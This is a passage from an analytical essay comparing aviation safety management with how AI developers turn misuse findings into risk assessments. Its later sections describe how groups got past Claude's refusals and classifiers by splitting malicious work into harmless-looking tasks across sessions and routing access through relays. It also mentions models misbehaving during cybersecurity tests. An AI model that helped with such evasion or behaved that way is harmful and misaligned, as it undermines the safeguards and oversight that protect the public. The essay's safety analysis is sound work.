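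Before the accident, the FAA and ASIAS were monitoring indicators of collision risk across the country, and Reagan National did not stand out. The analyses combined all the traffic at an airport, which hid the problem with helicopters. Another obvious indicator, the rate at which airliners' collision-avoidance systems order pilots to climb or descend, would have been misleading. Between February 2020 and February 2025, pilots near Reagan National received 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked. But to avoid false alarms, the systems give no orders below 900 feet. Helicopters near the runway were supposed to stay below 200 feet, so the indicator could not detect the hazard where it was greatest. The systems also give a weaker warning at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport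 did not record it for later analysis.

A map and simple geometry would have revealed more than these statistics. A helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank of the river, where Route 4 ran, would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach to runway 33. That margin shrank if the helicopter flew a little too high or drifted away from the bank. Data from January 2024 to January 2025 show that 260 of the 523 helicopters that flew the relevant part of the route exceeded the height limit at some point. The FAA had never designed the routes to keep helicopters away from airliners, but three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying below the limit would do so. In practice, the control relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners, which is difficult at night over a city.

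Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters around the airport through their employers' programmes. In April 2024, a pilot used NASA's reporting system to report a helicopter about 300 feet below their aircraft on approach, and asked for better separation. A former quality control specialist at the tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and described facing retaliation for raising concerns.

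The Army knew even less. Its database listed no near misses around the airport since October 2019. Helicopters triggered alarms in airliners, but nobody routinely told the helicopter operators. The Army also had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data, which could have shown how often they flew too high. Defence policy required such a programme, but an Army official testified that it had never received funding.

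The NTSB found several causes, including the route's position, the FAA's failure to review routes and available data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations. FAA rules called for an annual review of each route, so the loop failed at a step the agency already required. The NTSB had warned for years that pilots needed better equipment for seeing nearby traffic. As recently as November 2024, the FAA answered one of the NTSB's recommendations by saying that existing requirements were adequate. In the NTSB's simulation, the better equipment would have alerted the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision, compared with the warning of about 20 seconds they got.

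In March 2025 the FAA removed the part of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts and stopped using runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. It later removed the rest of the route. These changes required no new technology, and the agency could have made them years earlier.

### The analysis that nobody reopened: UPS 2976

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft broke away from the wing during take-off at Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft crashed just beyond the airport, killing three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The NTSB has not yet given an official cause. At the end of a hearing in May 2026, it said it hoped to finish the investigation by May 2027 (NTSB, 2026). But the documents and testimony it has released give an unusually complete history of the warnings.

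The rear of each wing engine's mounting hangs from two metal lugs, which hold a steel bearing between them. The bearing's outer ring had cracked along its grease groove. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, first learned of a broken bearing on an MD-11 in 2002. In September 2007 a maintenance company found another broken bearing and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights.

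Boeing's safety review board concluded that the broken bearing was "not a safety issue". It reasoned that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine, and that mechanics would notice a broken bearing during routine inspections every 30 months. In the first argument, the board treated the lugs as independent, but a broken bearing could damage both. An FAA adviser testified that the discovery of a crack in a lug never reached the formal review, and that the conclusion might have been very different if it had.

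Boeing designed a bearing without the groove and recommended it to airlines in 2008 in a service letter, a type of document that manufacturers normally use for routine information. The letter described one broken bearing and did not mention the cracked lug. In February 2011 Boeing revised the letter to tell airlines of four failures on three aircraft, but again left out the damage to the lugs. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* notes that the revised letter did not describe the failure as a danger to flight and still allowed airlines to install the old bearing.

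The investigator in charge testified that UPS read both versions and decided that no action was necessary (*NTSB Says UPS Didn't Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect*, Claims Journal, 2026). UPS blames Boeing's assurances. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing put an improved inspection into the maintenance manual but never added it to the schedule that would have made it compulsory. UPS therefore had some reason to rely on the manufacturer, though a careful engineer might have asked why Boeing had redesigned a part whose failure supposedly did not matter.

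An older bulletin, issued by McDonnell Douglas in 1980, had contained a better answer. It followed the 1979 crash in Chicago of a DC-10 that had lost an engine, and it covered the same kind of bearing failure on the DC-10, from which the company developed the MD-11. A former accident investigator told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the bulletin called the failure a "safety of flight condition". Boeing also no longer has its analysis of the 2002 case. A company that loses its old risk assessments cannot check whether new evidence contradicts them.

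The warnings were also scattered. Of ten earlier bearing failures that investigators have found, operators reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA. Only two were reported to both, and one was reported to neither. An analyst at either organisation would have seen only some of the failures, spread over two decades.

In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines wait until 29,260 flights, instead of 19,900, before the first detailed inspection of the lugs and other structures. Boeing based its supporting calculation on data used to certify the aircraft. The FAA agreed, although the cracked lug of 2007 had come from an aircraft with less than a third as many flights as the old limit. The aircraft that crashed at Louisville had made 21,043 flights, so under the old rule it would already have had the inspection, and mechanics might well have found the damage.

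After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s, found broken bearing rings on three and retired the fleet. In May 2026 the FAA allowed other airlines to fly the MD-11 again, with new bearings that they must replace every 4,000 flights.

### Which organisations had an SMS?

The accidents span half a century, and the earliest happened long before anyone required safety management systems. Most involved more than one kind of failure.

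| Accident | Main failure | Other failures | SMS at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1974 | Advice without force | The NTSB and Convair's engineer could not act | None |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Control slow to arrive | No training during the wait | ICAO's requirement for airlines took effect that January |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Risk judged tolerable | Control slow to arrive | FAA had one; ICAO required one for airlines; US law did not require one for Boeing |
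| Reagan National, 2025 | Data never analysed | NTSB's advice had no force | FAA and PSA had one; the Army's was incomplete |
| UPS 2976, 2025 | Risk judged tolerable | Advice without force; scattered reports | UPS had one at the time of the crash, but no US rule had required it in 2008 or 2011 |

An SMS would have made several of these warnings more likely to change controls. Under today's Part 5, an airline that found a cracked lug would have to consider whether the hazard was new and whether to notify the manufacturer. At Reagan National, however, the organisation with the most data already had an SMS. PSA also had one and reviewed the pooled data every month, but its rules did not require pilots to report the weaker traffic warnings. PSA considered Reagan National difficult mainly because of problems on the ground.

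### A case in which the loop worked

On 17 January 2008, a British Airways Boeing 777 was about to land at Heathrow when both engines failed to deliver the power it needed. The aircraft came down short of the runway, but all 152 people on board survived. British investigators concluded that ice had probably built up in the fuel system during the cold flight from Beijing, then broken loose and blocked the flow of fuel through a heat exchanger in each engine.

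That September the FAA required new procedures on 777s with the same Rolls-Royce engines. After a long flight in cold air, for example, crews had to run the engines briefly at high power before descending, to clear any ice while it was still harmless. In November one engine on a Delta 777 lost power over Montana. The crew followed the emergency procedure and descended, and the engine recovered.

The investigators found that ice had probably blocked the same part of the engine. They treated the event as evidence that procedures alone were not enough, rather than blaming the crew or ordering more training. Rolls-Royce redesigned the heat exchanger so that ice could not block it as easily, and regulators required airlines to install the new part by the start of 2011. In terms of the assurance loop, an interim control proved inadequate in service, the finding went back to risk management, and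 a stronger control followed.

The 777 case resembles that of the 737 MAX. In both, the authorities relied on pilots to follow a new procedure until the manufacturer had a permanent fix, and the fault came back within months. The 777 procedure was probably the better control, because it gave crews time to act at high altitude and an airliner can fly on one engine. But luck also helped, and if ice had blocked both of Delta's engines near the ground, the same decisions might now be considered failures.

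### How clear were the warnings?

Large organisations receive so many warnings that anyone who looks back from a crash will find some. An NTSB board member said of the broken MD-11 bearings, "We had something here, we just didn't do anything about it" (Air Data News). That is true, but Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half concern potential safety issues, and between 50 and 100 lead to an airworthiness directive, according to testimony reported by Aviation Week. So at least 95% of the potential safety issues do not lead to a compulsory fix, and nearly all of those are forgotten because no accident follows. FAA officials also testified that the four bearing reports they received, spread over years, would not have been enough to show a trend (NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*).

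The same applies at Reagan National. Pilots filed 16,116 reports about the airport in that period, and the 85 about helicopters were about half of one per cent of them. The 15,214 close approaches include many in which a pilot had the other aircraft in sight and was following the rules. Without the same count from other airports, that figure cannot show that the airport was unusually dangerous.

The lack of a collision before 2025 was also weak evidence of safety. If every close approach carried the same risk, 15,214 without a collision would put the upper limit on that risk at about one in 5,000, by the same calculation used for other rare events. At 390 close approaches a month, a risk that high would mean a collision about every 13 months on average.

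A fairer test is whether a rule written in advance and applied to every warning would have picked out the important ones without overwhelming the organisation. Air France 447 is the least clear case. French investigators studied 13 earlier losses of airspeed readings, and the crews kept control in all of them. A rule strict enough to ground the A330 after those events would have grounded many other aircraft too.

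The other four cases look worse for the organisations, because each had a warning that contradicted an assumption that safety depended on. The DC-10's designers had assumed that a closed handle meant a locked door, but at Windsor the handle was closed and the door was not locked. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure, but the Lion Air crew could not. In its analysis of the MD-11, Boeing assumed that the lugs would survive a broken bearing, but mechanics had found a cracked lug. At Reagan National, pilots assumed that the height limit kept them clear of airliners, but a simple drawing would have shown a gap of only 75 feet.

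Warnings like these are much rarer than ordinary reports, and a company can recognise them without a trend. It can record the main assumptions behind each control in its hazard log and reopen the assessment as soon as one proves false. Boeing's engineers would then have reassessed the cracked lug in 2007, without waiting for more bearings to break. This approach would still miss dangers that depend on assumptions nobody has thought to write down.

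### Failures an AI developer could repeat

An AI developer could repeat all five failures, but two seem especially likely. It may hold evidence of misuse in millions of conversations that nobody has searched, just as the FAA held unsearched evidence in its radar data. It may also judge a failed safeguard tolerable because another should catch what it misses, as Boeing did with the second lug. The ransomware customer, however, got past both refusal and monitoring with one trick. Slow fixes should be less of a problem for a developer that runs the model on its own computers, because it can change the model for every customer at once. If other companies run their own copies, the developer may only be able to send them a bulletin and hope they follow it, as McDonnell Douglas did in 1972.

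## Does the system make flying safer?

Flying has certainly become safer. It is less certain that organisations with an SMS perform better than those without one, and there is very little direct evidence that the assurance loop causes any improvement. Accident reports show how the loop fails, but they don't cover the crashes it prevented.

### Forty years of improvement before the SMS

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that one passenger died for every 13.7 million who boarded a commercial flight worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one in 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. The risk roughly halved in each of the next three decades and then fell faster, from one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017. The accident rate can still rise from one year to the next. ICAO counted 95 accidents on scheduled flights in 2024,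 or 2.56 per million departures, up from 1.87 in 2023, though most were not fatal.

The faster fall came in the decade when ICAO's SMS requirement for airlines took effect, so the timing is consistent with a benefit. The American record fits less well, because the 83% fall in the risk of death that the FAA reports for 1998 to 2008 came before American airlines had to have an SMS. No passenger died in an accident on an American airline of the kind Part 5 first covered from February 2009 to April 2018, and those airlines had until January 2018 to comply. But some of them had started early through a voluntary FAA pilot project that began in 2007 (FAA, 2024). National accident rates can't separate the effect of the SMS from the effects of other changes.

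### The Australian review

A better method is to compare organisations that have an SMS with similar ones that don't. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates accidents, commissioned a search for such comparisons in any industry. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012) found 2,009 articles published since 1980, but only 37 measured the effect of all or part of an SMS on safety.

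| What the studies measured | Workplace injuries | Rare catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective results, such as accident rates or observed behaviour | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Only what people said in surveys | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 23 | 14 | 37 |

Only three of the 37 studies were about aviation, and none of those compared accident rates with and without an SMS. One surveyed aircraft mechanics about their errors, another examined which parts of an airline's SMS most influenced the others, and the third found that employees in the United Arab Emirates had better attitudes to safety where their workplace had an SMS.

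Most of the studies with objective results found that some aspect of an SMS was associated with better safety. Bottani, Monica and Vignali reported that Italian manufacturers with an SMS averaged 7.03 accidents a year, compared with 15.05 for those without. But companies that choose to adopt an SMS may already care more about safety than those that don't. Surveys can also mislead when the same manager rates both the company's SMS and its safety, because an optimistic manager will give both high marks, making the two appear related.

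Thomas found one randomised trial, a design that avoids the problem of self-selection. It covered 15 American manufacturing sites and showed that outside help could improve a company's safety programme, for instance by involving workers more, but the researchers did not report whether fewer people got hurt.

The results for workplace injuries may not apply to air crashes. Elliott and colleagues found only weak evidence that injury rates at American companies predicted major accidents, since a company can be good at preventing falls from ladders and still have an explosion. Few studies of rare catastrophes have objective data. One of them found that a standard audit of safety management at hazardous sites in Europe did not predict leaks of dangerous material. Another found lower accident rates on British offshore oil and gas installations where managers were more committed to safety.

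Researchers also disagreed about which parts of an SMS matter. In Thai construction, incident investigations, inspections, control of subcontractors and safety incentives were associated with fewer accidents. In American manufacturing, the important elements included tracking whether the company had controlled its hazards. The evidence most relevant to the assurance loop came from the Netherlands, where Hale and colleagues compared attempts to improve workplace safety. The more successful ones tended to strengthen monitoring and learning, but they also encouraged managers to talk with workers and had energetic people in charge, so their success can't be attributed to the loop alone.

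According to the review's published summary, an SMS "does appear to reduce accidents" in high-risk industries. Thomas is less confident in the review itself, writing that even the latest research cannot adequately answer whether these systems are effective. This more cautious view is closer to the evidence. An earlier review, described in the Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management systems*, found in 2005 that there was too little evidence to judge workplace health and safety systems.

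When companies asked the FAA for studies showing that an SMS lowers accident rates, the agency replied in 2024 that it "acknowledges the lack of studies". It relied partly on anecdotes from its voluntary programme. One participant said that managers now took formal action on low-risk problems within 90 days and on high-risk ones within hours. This is useful evidence that the loop can speed up decisions, but it does not show whether those decisions were good. A consultancy told the FAA that business aircraft operators at the top stage of a voluntary industry standard had not had a fatal accident in 20 years. The agency could not confirm this, and operators that reach the top stage were probably among the most careful to begin with.

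### How the FAA counted preventable accidents

Without such studies, the FAA estimated the benefits of its rules by judging which past accidents an SMS could have "mitigated", meaning prevented or made less harmful.

| | 2010 proposal | 2015 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would need an SMS | Airlines | Airlines | Charter, commuter and sightseeing operators; aircraft makers |
| Accidents an SMS could have mitigated | 172 in ten years | 123 in the same ten years | 35 charter and commuter, 4 sightseeing and 11 linked to design or production, in five years |
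| Estimated benefits | $1,143 million over 20 years | $205–472 million over 10 years | No figure |
| Estimated costs, without new controls | $711 million over 20 years | $224 million over 10 years | $47 million a year |

In its 2010 proposal, the FAA discussed the crash of an Air Midwest aircraft just after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, in January 2003, which killed 21 people. Mechanics had recently misadjusted its elevator controls. The airline had sent the aircraft to a facility that was not a certified repair station, where a separate contractor supplied the mechanics. According to the FAA, an airline with an SMS would have analysed this arrangement before agreeing to it and noticed that the facility lacked certification, that several contractors shared the work, and that the airline had too few experienced people there to supervise it. The airline might then have judged the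 risk unacceptable and chosen a certified repair station.

Each step is plausible, but the FAA had the benefit of hindsight, which the managers who signed the contract lacked. The SMS would have prevented the crash only if the airline had started the analysis, noticed the hazards, judged the risk unacceptable and chosen a control that worked. If each step had a 70% chance of going right, all four would go right only 24% of the time. The Boeing engineers who reviewed the broken MD-11 bearings began such a process but went wrong at the third step, judging the risk.

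The National Air Transportation Association (NATA), which represents aviation businesses, supported the rule in general but called the cost-benefit analysis "deeply flawed". In its *Statement re: Docket Number FAA-2009-0671* (2011), NATA mainly objected that the FAA counted the benefits of new risk controls but not their cost. An SMS that finds hazards does little good until the company pays to reduce them. NATA also complained that the FAA treated the maintenance facility in the Charlotte example as a hazard without offering evidence, even though the rules allowed airlines to use such facilities.

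The FAA cut its estimates sharply but still left out the cost of new controls. In its *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the low estimate of benefits is smaller than the cost of running the SMS alone. Congress had ordered the FAA to issue the rule, so its adoption did not depend on how benefits compared with costs.

By 2024 the FAA had stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits. It explained that to estimate one, it would need to know how much harm accidents cause in an average year, what share of that harm an SMS could address, and how likely the SMS would be to succeed. It wrote that the last of these "is uncertain".

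The rule could still be worth its cost. The US Transportation Department valued preventing a death at $12.5 million in 2022, so preventing four deaths a year would cover the $47 million. Charter, commuter and sightseeing accidents killed an average of 27 people a year from 2015 to 2019, so an SMS would have to prevent about one in seven of those deaths. That share would be lower if it also prevented injuries and damage, but higher once operators paid for new controls. This is a reasonable bet, though the FAA had no measurements showing that an SMS prevents that many deaths.

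### Why proof is hard

Accidents are rare even among charter operators, which have far more of them than airlines do. When the FAA issued the 2024 rule, 40 of about 1,850 charter and commuter operators had a complete SMS under the voluntary programme. The whole group averaged 43 accidents a year, so 40 operators of typical size would have about five accidents in five years. If their SMSs prevented half of these, a researcher would see two or three. But there would be about a 16% chance of seeing two or fewer even if the SMSs did nothing, so a real halving of the risk could easily be mistaken for luck.

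Airlines make many flights, which gives researchers a lot of data, but every American airline covered by the 2015 rule had an SMS by 2018, so researchers can no longer compare them with similar American airlines that have none. They could compare the same airlines before and after adoption, but over those years the airlines also bought newer aircraft, changed their training and joined programmes for pooling data. Many also had some parts of an SMS, such as confidential reporting, before they adopted the full system, so the earlier data don't show how safe they were without any of it.

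Outsiders also have trouble getting the data. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report by a National Academies expert committee, says that the sensitivity of aviation data and the lack of public data sets limit open research on methods of analysis. Confidentiality persuades airlines and pilots to share their reports, but it also makes it harder to find out whether those reports improve safety.

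Accident precursors can provide partial evidence, as they do for CAST's safety enhancements. A researcher with several airlines' flight data could compare unstable approaches at airlines that had reassessed a failed control with those at airlines that had not yet. This would test the loop itself, but would not show how many accidents it had prevented.

### Safety on paper

Critics object, more fundamentally, that an SMS can keep many people busy without making anything safer. Safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish "safety work", the things people do in the name of safety, from "the safety of work", which is whether anyone is likely to get hurt. An audit is safety work, and it improves the safety of work only if somebody changes something because of it.

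Thomas also warns that companies tend to add activities to an SMS over the years and seldom drop any, because few managers would dare to suggest that a company could be safer with less safety management. Since budgets are limited, each addition may take time and money from activities that matter more, and nobody knows which those are. After the Australian review appeared, Darby (2013) asked in *SMS Under the Microscope*, an article in Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, whether people had "oversold" SMS.

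The National Academies committee supports SMS and thinks assurance is its most active part, but describes the same failure. Its members knew of organisations that had strictly followed the FAA's criteria, including those for collecting and analysing data, "without visible evidence that the SMS was then used to drive change". As a partial remedy, the committee suggests tracking how many reports employees make and how many changes follow, but it sets no target for either. A very low number of reports suggests that people have stopped reporting, and a very low number of changes suggests that managers are not responding. Too many changes can also be dangerous, because crews may struggle to keep up with procedures that keep changing.

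The National Academies committee also wants companies to look for more than values outside a preset limit. One of its examples is a NASA program, demonstrated in 2008, that learned the normal order in which pilots press cockpit buttons and then searched thousands of flights for unusual sequences. It found a pilot who had pressed the autopilot switch repeatedly at three points in the 16 minutes before landing, though no single press would have crossed a limit. An expert confirmed that the pilot had been confused about what the autopilot was doing.

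One helicopter crash shows why the argument about paperwork is hard to settle. In January 2020, a charter helicopter hit a hillside in Calabasas, California, killing all nine people on board. The operator had an SMS, but the NTSB found that it had no documented safety assurance evaluations, according to State Aviation Journal's *NTSB, Aviation Associations Comment on FAA Final Rule*. A critic could cite the crash as evidence that an SMS can exist mainly on paper. The FAA instead lists it among the accidents an SMS could have prevented, reasoning that the operator did not properly use the one it had.

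Both readings are fair, but the FAA's is a problem if people apply it to every failure. Rosenthal and colleagues, whose 2006 article Thomas quotes, noticed this habit in the chemical industry. Accidents had fallen less than expected after companies adopted management systems, and most practitioners concluded that the companies had not adopted "effective" ones. If an SMS counts as effective only when no accident happens, an accident can never be evidence that effective SMSs don't work. To test them fairly, researchers have to define "effective" in advance, for example as reassessing 90% of failed controls within a month, and then check whether companies that meet the definition have better safety records.

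Defenders of SMS can answer that some measures, such as parachutes, don't need a trial to show that they work. Thomas accepts that some parts of an SMS have a similar justification. For example, a company has to find out what caused a failure to prevent it from recurring. This is a good argument for the basic steps of the loop, because a company that never checks its controls will learn that one has failed only by luck or after an accident. The argument is weaker for the whole package, because the effect of a signed safety policy or a yearly evaluation is indirect and may be small, while a parachute's effect is large, immediate and obvious.

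### What evidence would an AI developer be importing?

The aviation evidence is too weak for an AI developer to promise that the loop will reduce misuse by a specific amount. The developer would be relying on the reasoning behind checking whether controls work, the judgment of regulators and accident investigators, and studies that mostly concern workplace injuries. Almost all of this evidence is about unintended harm rather than deliberate misuse.

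Hospitals have also had to decide whether to copy aviation. Patient Safety Learning's *The implementation of safety management systems in healthcare* (2025) summarises a review of their experience in five countries. The review starts from the premise that an SMS must suit its setting to be effective, and that healthcare therefore needs its own evidence. AI developers need their own evidence for the same reason.

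AI developers could collect this evidence much faster than airlines can, because safeguards against misuse fail often enough for the failures to be counted. Suppose a developer has 200 minor misuse findings in a year. It handles 100 of them, chosen at random, in its usual way, and puts the other 100 through the full loop, with a new risk assessment, a named owner and a later check. After 90 days, its staff try each original trick again. If the trick still works in 40 of the first group and 20 of the second, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The developer should not assign serious findings at random, so the trial could not show how well the loop handles them. But it would test the assurance loop more directly than any of the 37 studies in the Australian review.

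## Do misuse findings reach AI developers' risk assessments today?

A developer would learn little from a trial of the assurance loop if its misuse findings already went through a similar process. Part of such a process is publicly visible at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all look for misuse, publish reports on it, ban accounts and improve their filters. It is much harder to find a case in which a customer's misuse changed a company's estimate of how dangerous its models are. Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings in August 2026, but gave reasons other than customer misuse.

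### Response and revision

A company responds to a case when it closes the account, patches the filter the customer got past, or warns the authorities. It revises its assessment when it changes what it has recorded about the risk, such as the estimated probability, an assumption behind the estimate, or the threshold at which stronger safeguards apply. Reopening an estimate and recording why it still holds also counts as a revision.

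Part 5 makes a similar distinction. An airline corrects people who ignore a control, but it must reassess the risk when people follow the control and it fails. If a developer only bans the customer who split up the ransomware, its risk register still contains the mistaken assumption that refusal and monitoring would stop such a customer.

Outsiders can see how a company responds to misuse more easily than whether it revises its risk assessment. Companies keep much of their risk work confidential, sometimes for good reasons, such as not telling attackers which trick worked. A company may therefore have revised its assessment without publishing the revision.

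### Three companies compared

Anthropic has the most detailed record of the three for 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes cases from the preceding nine months in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biology. Version 3.4 of the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. The policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and the company published reports in February and August.

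OpenAI has reported on misuse since February 2024, and by October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, it decides which dangers to track partly from its own research and internal "signals", which could include misuse findings. Google's threat analysts described in January 2025 how state-backed hackers used its Gemini model, and in 2026 they reported on attempts to copy the abilities of AI models. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework provides for updating the safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release, as the company revises its threat models.

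| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it find and publish misuse? | Yes, most recently in September 2026 | Yes, since February 2024 | Yes, in January 2025 and in 2026 |
| Does its framework name misuse findings as an input to risk assessment? | Partly (July 2026) | Indirectly (April 2025) | Indirectly (2025) |
| Does a risk report or system card show a change because of one? | No clear case; two ratings rose in August 2026 for other reasons | Not examined | Not examined |

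The comparison leaves out OpenAI's and Google's 2026 system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, so "not examined" does not imply a judgment of either company. Newer frameworks may also have replaced the 2025 versions.

### How Anthropic responds to misuse

One case in the September report closely resembles the invented ransomware customer. An Iranian group used free accounts to build spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran, and divided the projects into web development tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic's model, Claude, refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the group spread the work over later, smaller sessions.

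Anthropic sensibly banned the accounts, shared the findings with others and used them to improve its safeguards. But it did not publish how often the divided requests got through, before or after the improvement, so readers cannot tell how badly the control had failed or whether it now works.

The company went further after it found people using Claude to develop conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen had Claude write guidance software for rockets, hiding its purpose and splitting the work across sessions. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what went wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and later launched new classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, for explosives and weapons development. Its researchers also built new tests of how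 well models can help with such work. Those tests could support a revision because they produce evidence about the size of the risk.

Anthropic also looks for patterns across cases, which the FAA warns that airlines often fail to do. It analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that technical skill was a poor sign of a dangerous user, and that the way a user organised AI systems to carry out an attack was a better one. The change it reported in response was to its detection of misuse, where it updated its classifiers.

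### Where the policy sends a finding

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, a risk report must describe the dangers considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and how effective they are, and the remaining risk. The evidence consists of test results and, "as appropriate", other evidence the company considered. A misuse finding fits that description, but the policy does not expressly require the company to consider one. The policy includes threat intelligence, the work of finding out what attackers are doing, as a safeguard that helps the company track jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's restrictions.

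The policy also provides for analyses between regular reports, but only when Anthropic has a new model that is significantly more capable or significantly riskier than earlier ones. A failed safeguard on an existing model does not trigger one. A finding that arrives just after the cut-off date for one report could therefore wait about seven months for the next, although staff might act on it much sooner. Under Part 5, a failed control triggers risk management, just as a new system does.

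Some misuse findings have no obvious place in the risk reports. The policy requires the reports to cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might carry out sabotage, and AI that automates research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the August report leaves cyber risk out of its core threats. An attack on one hospital would not meet the policy's description of catastrophic risk, which concerns dangers such as the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic handles lesser harms under its usage policy and other work, and may assess them separately. But the risk reports contain no rating for the kind of misuse in the Iranian spyware case, so they do not show whether that case changed an estimate.

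In October 2024, Anthropic planned to update its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring and incident response (Anthropic, 2026). Under this plan, findings would inform a control but not the risk estimate. In May 2025, the company went further and said it would keep checking how far the main points of its safeguards report still held.

By February 2026, however, Anthropic had given less priority to offline monitoring, in which software examines conversations after they have ended, saying that the results had not been "actionable enough to prioritize". The company had previously described this monitoring as a possible way to identify jailbreaks that people were using in practice. It still paid outside firms to search criminal forums for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, and more than 100 hackers a month took part in a programme that paid up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that worked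 across many questions. Evidence from customers is still the only way to learn what people actually do, because the hackers test what a skilled person can do to a safeguard.

### Two ratings that changed

The clearest example is Anthropic's revision of a risk assessment because its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months on contractors' conversations. In February, Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological misuse of its models as "very low but not negligible", without considering the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. In August it corrected that rating to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

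The setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the logging, so Anthropic had to review the raw transcripts. A newer model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests of the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic had found no harm and had closed the gap, but it still changed the estimate because an assumption behind it had been false. It also said that other gaps of the same kind were now more likely. Boeing's engineers should have done the same when mechanics found a cracked lug. Anthropic's finding does not show what the company does when a customer defeats a safeguard that is on, because it concerned one that was switched off.

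The other rating covered the risk of AI systems causing catastrophic harm through their own behaviour. Anthropic raised it from very low to low after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, and repeated the explanation in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it had become less certain (The Next Web). This is a good precedent for misuse findings, which will often make an estimate less certain without showing what should replace it. Outside reviewers have not filled the gap so far. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research but not its section on misuse.

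### Following the chikungunya case

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biological classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. Such research can help with vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The work was planned for a military institute in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service.

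Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had worked. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude by routing their requests through the United States. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to get the relay networks taken down, and informed other AI developers and governments.

The operator was back within days of the ban. Within weeks, it had changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit papers from the chikungunya research. Anthropic is still banning accounts it connects with the group. It deserves credit for checking whether the ban had worked and reporting that it had not.

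In the September report, Anthropic concluded from this and four other biology cases that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on who they are and where they work. In two of the cases, researchers redesigned toxins and venoms largely without interference, because Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons. A classifier cannot reliably tell whether someone studying a new molecule is developing a painkiller or a poison.

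This comes close to a revision, because Anthropic now states that one of its controls is not sufficient on its own. Yet it is hard to tell how much difference the cases made. In February the company was already letting vetted organisations use models without the biological filters, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions. It had also already put stronger limits on biology in Claude Fable 5, which it attributes to uncertainty about what its newest models can do. The cases may have strengthened a decision the company had already made.

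There is less evidence that the case reached the risk assessment itself. The August report covers the period up to 15 July, which includes the case, but the reported reason for correcting the biological rating was the contractor gap. The Next Web does not mention the chikungunya case, though a news article could easily leave it out. On 26 May Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic). The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people make such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can replace scarce human experts. Evidence that state-linked virologists want access would more naturally support a stricter threshold, so it is probably a coincidence that the revision and the case share a month.

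Such a finding could inform the probabilities in Anthropic's own risk estimate. According to Mowshowitz, the August report gives each well-resourced group a 1–10% chance of attempting to design a new weapon, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use within a decade. Multiplying these puts the chance that a given group's weapon is developed and used at between one in 200,000 and one in 500. With ten such groups, the total would be between one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz quotes.

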